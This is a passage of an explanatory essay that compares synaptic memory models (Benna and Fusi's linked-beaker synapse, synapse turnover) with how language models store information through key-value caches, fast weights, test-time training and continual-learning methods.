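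Suppose each synapse is either weak or strong, and each new memory is a random pattern of weak and strong synapses. Each synapse takes on the value the pattern requires with probability q, and otherwise stays as it was. After t more memories, the clarity of the original one, measured as signal divided by noise, is about

S = √N · q · (1 − q)^t

where N is the number of synapses. The memory is lost when S falls below 1. With q = 0.5 and N = 10¹⁴, S starts at 5 million, but it halves with each new memory, so the original lasts for only 22 more. Ten times as many synapses would add fewer than two to that number.

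Synapses that change less often keep memories for longer. The best value of q is about 2.7/√N, which lets a memory survive the storage of nearly 4 million others. But S then starts at only 2.7, so even a new memory is barely detectable. In 2005, Fusi and colleagues reduced this problem with their cascade model, in which a synapse can become harder to change without changing its strength. A memory in this model starts clear and fades roughly as 1/t, and its lifetime still grows as √N.

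Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, did much better by giving each synapse several linked variables. They compare a synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level of liquid in the first beaker is the synapse's strength. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid to that beaker, and weakening it removes some. The liquid then slowly evens out along the row. For beaker k, the level u_k (unrelated to the u of short-term plasticity) follows

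C_k · du_k/dt = g_(k−1) · (u_(k−1) − u_k) + g_k · (u_(k+1) − u_k)

where C_k is the size of the beaker and g_k is the width of the tube to the next one. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and each tube is half as wide, so each beaker responds about four times as slowly as the last. The tubes let liquid flow both ways. A recent change therefore spreads into the slow beakers, and the slow beakers later pull the first one back towards its earlier level.

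With these sizes, a memory fades as 1/√t, far more slowly than in the simple model. The slowest timescale with m beakers is about 2^(2m+1) memories, so each added beaker quadruples it. With 12 beakers it is about 34 million memories, or 64 years at one memory a minute.

If clarity starts near √N and fades as 1/√t, it reaches 1 when t is about N. The exact result is a little lower, N/log N, because the traces of older memories add noise. Slower fading wouldn't help, because the old traces would then add up without limit and leave the synapse stuck at its maximum or minimum strength.

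| Type of synapse | Memory lifetime grows as | Value for N = 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, changes easily | log N | 32 |
| Simple and slow to change, or cascade | √N | 10 million |
| Several linked variables | N/log N | 3 trillion |

The last column uses natural logarithms and ignores constant factors, so its first entry is 32 instead of 22. At one memory per second, the three lifetimes are about half a minute, four months and 100,000 years. Benna and Fusi put the gain from the second row to the third at almost 10⁷ for a human brain, but that estimate leaves out the logarithm, and including it lowers the gain to about 300,000.

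By the same formulas, about 200 million of Benna and Fusi's synapses would keep a memory as long as 10¹⁴ slow simple ones. A honeybee has about a billion synapses. So in this theory, how a synapse changes can matter far more than how many there are. The theory also implies that measuring a synapse's size can't reveal everything it stores, because two synapses of the same size can have different levels in their hidden beakers. For example, after a long series of strengthening signals, a weakening signal has only a temporary effect because the slow beakers are still full.

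The model also explains why spaced practice works better than cramming. Rapid repetitions push the first beaker to its upper limit, and the excess is lost. Repetitions too far apart let the level settle in between, so little accumulates.

These results assume that memories are random and unrelated, but people mostly learn things that fit with what they already know. Benna and Fusi also assume an ideal observer who can see every relevant synapse, while a real neuron receives signals only through its own. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses, √N is 100 and N/log N is about 1,100, so the gain is only elevenfold. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, measured capacity as total information instead of lifetime. They found that below a certain number of synapses per neuron, comparable to the numbers in real brains, synapses with a few fixed strengths store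 about as much as ones with unlimited range.

The model tolerates large errors in the sizes of the beakers and tubes, but its memory gets much worse if strengthening and weakening don't cancel out on average. The model is also still mostly theoretical. To test it, Benna and Fusi suggest strengthening and weakening a real synapse at random about a thousand times and measuring how long each change affects its strength. If the model is right, this effect should shrink in proportion to the logarithm of time.

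### Synapses that don't last

A memory can last for decades only if the material that stores it lasts as long, or if the memory is copied before that material wears out. According to Fusi, the molecules known to change a synapse's strength survive for only a few hours to a few months. In 1984, Francis Crick suggested how a group of molecules in a synapse could keep its state while every molecule in it was replaced. If most copies of a molecule are switched on, they could switch on each new copy, and if most are off, new copies would stay off. This works best for a switch with two positions, and Benna and Fusi's slowest variable needs only two.

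Crick's solution fails if the whole synapse disappears. In 2015, Alessio Attardo and colleagues watched spines in the hippocampus of living mice and estimated that they lasted one to two weeks on average. At that rate, nearly all the connections they studied would be replaced within about six weeks. Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in the same part of the hippocampus, though in rats and on different branches of the neurons. Many spines in the cortex last much longer, which fits the common view that the hippocampus holds memories temporarily while the cortex gradually takes them over.

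The neural activity that represents a thing can also change. Carl Schoonover and colleagues (2021) recorded neurons in the smell-processing cortex of mice for weeks. On any one day, they could tell from the neurons' activity which odour a mouse was smelling. But a program trained on the first day's activity did little better than chance after 32 days. The mice may still have remembered the odours, since other brain regions may adjust to the changing activity. Still, it is hard to see how a memory could consist of a fixed set of synaptic strengths if the activity patterns it relies on keep changing.

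Some researchers conclude that part of memory lies inside neurons. In 2014, Fredrik Johansson and colleagues trained single neurons in the cerebellum of ferrets by stimulating the fibres that lead to them. Each neuron learned to pause at the right moment after a signal, even though the signal contained no information about timing. The researchers argued that the neuron must store the delay internally, because making a synapse stronger or weaker can't by itself set when the neuron responds.

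In a more controversial experiment in 2018, David Glanzman and colleagues gave electric shocks to sea slugs called sea hares, which made them withdraw a part of the body for longer when touched. They then injected RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions, from the shocked animals into others. The recipients also withdrew for longer, unless the researchers blocked a chemical change to DNA that can keep genes switched off. Glanzman took this as evidence that cells store memories in how they regulate their genes. But the recipients became more sensitive in general, and RNA might cause that without carrying a specific memory. A stronger test would transfer a particular association, such as between an odour and a shock, and check whether the recipients react to that odour but not to others.

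## Fixed weights and changing memory in language models

A synapse changes with every spike that reaches it, and the brain has no separate period for learning. Olin-Ammentorp points out that people can apply new information as soon as they have it. Developers of language models first train a model and then run it, usually without changing its parameters again, which is why some people describe a deployed model as a frozen brain. But a running model also stores other numbers, which change with every word and can outnumber the parameters.

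### What changes while a model runs

A language model passes each token of a text through many layers. The parameters determine what each layer does. The intermediate results, or activations, depend on the text, and the model discards most of them once it has processed the token. It keeps two kinds, keys and values, because its attention layers use them to process later tokens.

In an attention layer, the model multiplies each token's activations by three fixed matrices to get three short lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The value holds information that may be useful later, the key acts as its label, and the query specifies what the current token needs. The layer compares the current query with every key so far and outputs a weighted average of the values:

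y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

The weight aᵢ is exp(kᵢ·q) divided by the sum of exp(kⱼ·q) over all tokens j. The dot product kᵢ·q multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This step, called softmax, gives most of the weight to the keys that match the query best.

The memory grows by one key and one value per token, so developers have to set a maximum length, the context window, as Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, explain. Each layer has several sets of keys and values, called key-value heads, and the amount stored per token is

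2 × layers × key-value heads × head size

where the 2 stands for a key and a value, and the head size is the length of each list.

Qwen3-235B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025, has 94 layers, each with 4 key-value heads of size 128. It therefore stores 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 = 96,256 numbers for each token. The July 2025 version has a context window of 262,144 tokens, so a full window takes about 25 billion numbers, equal to 11% of the model's parameter count of 235 billion.

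| Model | Numbers stored per token | Context window (tokens) | Stored in a full window | Compared with parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65,536 | 131,072 | 8.6 billion | 107% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96,256 | 262,144 | 25 billion | 11% |
| Kimi K2 | 35,136 | 131,072 | 4.6 billion | 0.5% |

The formula doesn't apply to Kimi K2, which saves memory by storing 576 numbers per layer and computing the keys and values from them. Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B can store more numbers about a single text than it has parameters.

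Each conversation needs its own keys and values, but all conversations can share one copy of the parameters. If 100 people filled Qwen3-235B's window at once, the system would store 2.5 trillion numbers for their keys and values, more than ten times the parameter count. Sharing is also a practical reason to keep the parameters fixed. If every conversation changed all the parameters, each would need its own copy, and the computer could no longer fetch the parameters from memory once and use them for many users.

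The usual model of short-term plasticity has two changing numbers per neuron, which together equal at most 0.2% of the number of synapses in the brain. By that measure, Qwen3-235B has proportionally more dynamic state than a brain, though the measure is incomplete because the brain's synaptic strengths can change too. Deployed models seem frozen because every conversation starts from the same parameters, not because they have too few changing numbers. In the brain, some changes last for years.

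### Attention as a set of fast weights

The line between parameters and memory is less sharp than it looks. Suppose an attention layer used the products kᵢ·q directly as weights, without softmax. Its output would be

y = v₁(k₁·q) + … + vₜ(kₜ·q) = (v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ) q

Here vkᵀ is a table, or matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. The bracket doesn't contain the query, so the layer can build it up as it reads:

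Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Wₜqₜ

The layer can now discard the individual keys and values and keep only W. It multiplies an input by W to get an output, as an ordinary layer does with its weights, but every token changes W. Researchers call the entries of W fast weights, and the trained parameters that produce the queries, keys and values slow weights. The method is called linear attention because the total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length as in ordinary attention.

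For example, suppose this memory stores the value v₁ = (2, 5) under the key k₁ = (1, 0) and the value v₂ = (4, 1) under the key k₂ = (0, 1). Adding the products v₁k₁ᵀ and v₂k₂ᵀ gives a matrix W with rows (2, 4) and (5, 1). Multiplying W by the query (1, 0) gives (2, 5), which is v₁.

If the second key is instead (0.6, 0.8), it overlaps with the first, because k₁·k₂ = 0.6. The rows of W become (4.4, 3.2) and (5.6, 0.8), and the query (1, 0) returns (4.4, 5.6). This is v₁ plus 0.6 times v₂, so the query no longer retrieves the first memory alone. Making the query ten times larger only makes the same mixture ten times larger. In ordinary attention, the larger query would make softmax give the first value 98% of the weight and return about (2.0, 4.9), which is close to v₁.

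At most 128 keys of length 128 can be at right angles to each other, so W can hold at most 128 pairs without interference. If the values also have length 128, W always contains 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. Ordinary attention stores 256 numbers per token for each head, so it needs more memory than W after 64 tokens, but it keeps every pair separate.

The delta rule is a better way to change W and can reduce the interference. It computes what W already returns for the new key and stores only the difference between that and the new value. In the example, W returns (1.2, 3) for the second key before the second pair is stored, so the rule adds (2.8, −2) times the key instead of (4, 1) times the key. The second key then returns exactly (4, 1). The first key returns (3.68, 3.8), which is still wrong but closer to (2, 5) than before. If the same pair arrives twice, simple addition also doubles the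 stored value, while the delta rule leaves it unchanged.

According to Irie and Gershman, models with ordinary attention are still much better at retrieving exact details. But fast weights with the delta rule can do some tasks that ordinary attention struggles with, such as tracking whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. Some developers combine both kinds of layer in one model.

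### From Hinton and Plaut to synapses

In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut gave each connection in a network two weights, one that changed slowly and one that changed quickly and soon faded. The connection's strength was the sum of the two. Hinton and Plaut used the fast weights to restore old memories that later learning had blurred. But both weights followed the same learning procedure at different speeds, so the network didn't learn how to change its fast weights.

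In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to produce the changes in another network's weights. He did this partly because a network that can rewrite its weights has much more room for temporary memory. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights but only n activations on each side. In 2021, Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber showed that linear attention is essentially the same method, and improved it with the delta rule.

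In their 2025 paper, Irie and Gershman suggest how a brain might do something similar. They compare the fast weights to a synapse's AMPA receptors, molecules on the receiving neuron that respond quickly to transmitter. Experiments can change these receptors within seconds, which is fast enough for working memory. They propose that the change depends on the sending neuron's activity (the key) and the calcium level in the receiving neuron (the value). They call the whole account speculative. If it is right, the brain's dynamic state is far larger than two numbers per neuron, because every connection has its own changing value.

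Irie and Gershman also suggest comparing the training of the slow weights with evolution, and changes in the fast weights with learning during a lifetime. On that view, fixed parameters don't prevent learning, just as people can learn although their genes stay the same. In 2023, for example, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues worked out by hand a set of slow weights that makes linear attention carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. These fixed weights contain a learning procedure, but what it learns is stored in the temporary memory.

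### Models that train on what they read

Some recent designs change part of a model's ordinary weights during use. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that continues its training on the text it is reading. The model predicts each token in a batch of about 1,000, compares the predictions with the actual tokens, and takes one step of gradient descent:

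W ← W − η∇ℓ(W)

Here ℓ is the average prediction error over the batch, ∇ℓ shows how that error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The model then reads the next batch with the new weights. Its attention covers only about the last 8,000 tokens, so any information it keeps from earlier text must be stored in the weights.

Only some of the weights in the last quarter of the model's blocks change. Each of these blocks also has a second set of weights that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in its original training. That training prepares the model for the updates by minimising its error after they are made. In a small test without attention, a model with ordinary training gained very little from updating its weights, while a model prepared this way did almost as well as one with full attention.

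The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 164 billion tokens. As texts grew to 128,000 tokens, the new design predicted them as well as full attention did, and it ran 2.7 times faster at that length. But the model returns to the same initial weights for each new text, so it retains nothing from earlier texts, just like an ordinary model. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) refines the approach by having the model choose the relevant passages and then train only on those.

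Google's Titans design adds a separate memory network that updates as the model reads and stores mostly what is surprising. *Titans* (2025) reports that it can handle more than 2 million tokens. Google didn't release the code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the system from the description. The memory also helped in their version, raising the score on a test of predicting which film a person would watch next from 0.34 to 0.44, almost level with an established method. But when they froze the rest of the model and updated only the memory on new text, accuracy didn't improve in the first 50 passes through the data and then slowly got worse. They suspect that the fixed layers couldn't use what the memory had learned. Their models were small and read text in short pieces, so the result only suggests that larger systems might have the same problem.

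*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) went further with a design called Hope. It replaces the fixed layers that normally hold a model's knowledge with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks adapt to the current text, and the slow ones keep information for longer, rather like the linked beakers in Benna and Fusi's model of a synapse.

| Test | Ordinary transformer | Titans | Hope |
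|---|---|---|---|
| Average on language and common-sense tests | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Finding a long identifier in 16,000 tokens | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| Retrieving facts from documents (FDA test) | 67.3 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

The models in the first row all had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, so Hope's lead there doesn't come from size. The other two rows show that compressing a text instead of keeping every key and value hurts performance. A version of Hope with ordinary attention did about as well as the transformer at finding the identifier.

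Behrouz and colleagues also gave models material on two languages they had never seen, Manchu and Kalamang, and asked for translations into English. An ordinary model that was taught the languages one after the other lost nearly everything it had gained from the material. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the ordinary model's results when it was taught each language separately. This is better evidence of continual learning than a long context window is, because the second language could have overwritten the first.

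### Moving new knowledge into the parameters

Developers can make a model keep new knowledge by training it further, but this often damages its old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) propose alternating between use and a "sleep" phase. During sleep, the model activates some unused parameters and copies recent knowledge into them, which protects the older parameters. It then writes its own practice material and trains on it, a step the researchers call dreaming.

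In one test, models had to absorb passages and later answer questions about them without seeing the text.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary further training | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Ordinary training on 200 passages produced almost no improvement, so putting text through a model again is evidently not enough for it to retain the facts. Most of Sleep's advantage came from dreaming, in which the model generates its own training data, as it does in SEAL. Even with the best method, the model got more than half the questions wrong.

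The same paper reports 80% on a set of visual puzzles, compared with 0% for a model that had only examples in its context. This comparison exaggerates how weak learning from context is, because the model had just a billion parameters and the final test used only eight puzzles. Larger models can solve many such puzzles from examples alone.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment from November 2026 in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights without gradient descent. The model had access to its weights and its marked answers, and used these to identify its errors and choose the edits. It became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself to more than 80% of the original accuracy on unseen image tasks, without reading the original weights. In one family of models, only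 the largest could do this, and the smaller ones made no edit or broke themselves. So size can affect whether a model can change itself, although the edit does not change the number of parameters.

These are still research results. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed models as "largely static".

### Amnesia, notes and retraining

Some researchers think that fixed weights keep models from becoming generally capable. In the *Nested Learning* paper, Behrouz and colleagues compare a deployed model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but can't form new lasting memories. The model can use what it learned in training and what is in its context window, but it retains nothing from the time between the two.

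The comparison with amnesia is apt, but the best-known patient kept much of his general capability. In 1953, surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could not remember new people or events for more than a short time. Yet his IQ two years later was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. He could hold a conversation and solve unfamiliar problems, as long as he didn't have to remember them later. A person can therefore be competent at many tasks, including new ones, without lasting memory of events, though Molaison needed such memory to live independently and never did so again.

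With practice, Molaison got better at tracing a shape in a mirror, and he kept the skill although he didn't remember practising. A deployed model can't gain skills in this way because its parameters are fixed, but its context holds far more than a person with amnesia can keep in mind.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that written notes are a poor substitute for such practice. He imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each failure, the teacher writes better instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Patel thought no instructions would be good enough, and he concluded that models' inability to learn on the job was a major reason they were less useful at work than people would expect from their test scores.

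The argument is strong for skills that people can't easily put into words, but much office work relies on facts and rules that they can. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested notes on tasks of that kind. After each task, their system turned feedback into written rules, and it retrieved the relevant ones when a similar task came up. They used two models with fixed parameters, Mistral Large and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The models started at the same level with and without the notes. Their success rates then rose as notes accumulated, but stayed flat without them. The researchers work for The Memory Company, which presumably has an interest in this result, but the comparison is fair. It shows that a system can improve with experience even if the model inside it doesn't change.

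Other comparisons favour changing the weights. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found that, on an adversarial task, updating the weights helped more with later tasks and caused less forgetting than learning from context did. The system had to keep replaying old experiences to learn efficiently from few examples. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares a wider range of methods on tasks that arrive in stages. Methods that improve the model's written instructions adapted quickly to each stage but did worse on later ones. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best when facts changed, though unreliable feedback could make it learn the wrong things. The paper concludes that some kinds of change require new weights, while notes and other outside aids can handle the rest.

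A system that works at one job for years has to compress its experience, either into notes or into weights, because there is too much to keep in context. Mordecki's estimate of the words a person meets by adulthood works out to roughly 7 to 74 million tokens a year. Qwen3-235B's context window would hold between one day and two weeks of that. Keeping a whole year in context would take 0.7 to 7 trillion stored numbers, 3 to 30 times the model's parameter count, and the model would have to search all of them for every new token.

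Developers already compress some of it by retraining. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gains over Kimi K3 show that a series of models can keep improving even though each model's weights are fixed once it is in use. But retraining is slow and expensive. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion parameters from scratch takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years. Retraining also teaches the model only what its developers choose to include, so a company's private routines won't be in the next version unless somebody trains the model on them.

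*Position* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from rewards, argues that training a system and then freezing it only delays the problem, because the world keeps changing after deployment. Many deployed systems still receive useful feedback that they could keep learning from, such as a programmer accepting or rejecting a suggestion.

But fixed weights have benefits that a brain doesn't need. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, rather than the computing required. Before companies rely on a model, they test its accuracy, safety and compatibility with other software, and the results apply only to the exact weights tested. If the weights change every day, nobody can be sure the results still hold. Developers may therefore keep weights fixed even once they know how to update them well.

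Models with fixed weights can already learn new tasks from their context, and notes let them carry some of that learning into later work, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that fixed weights rule out general capability. The claim that context, notes and retraining are enough for general capability is also too strong. It is most doubtful for skills that are hard to describe and jobs that build on years of experience, which researchers have tested least.

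A parameter count can't help decide between the two claims, because it doesn't measure how much a system changes or how long the changes last. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters whether its context window is empty or full. Tandon and colleagues gave their updating model and the ordinary ones the same number of parameters, but only the updating model trained on what it read. Sleep is a partial exception, because it brings extra parameters into use to store new knowledge. Without this expansion, an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on three mathematics contests fell by only about one percentage point.
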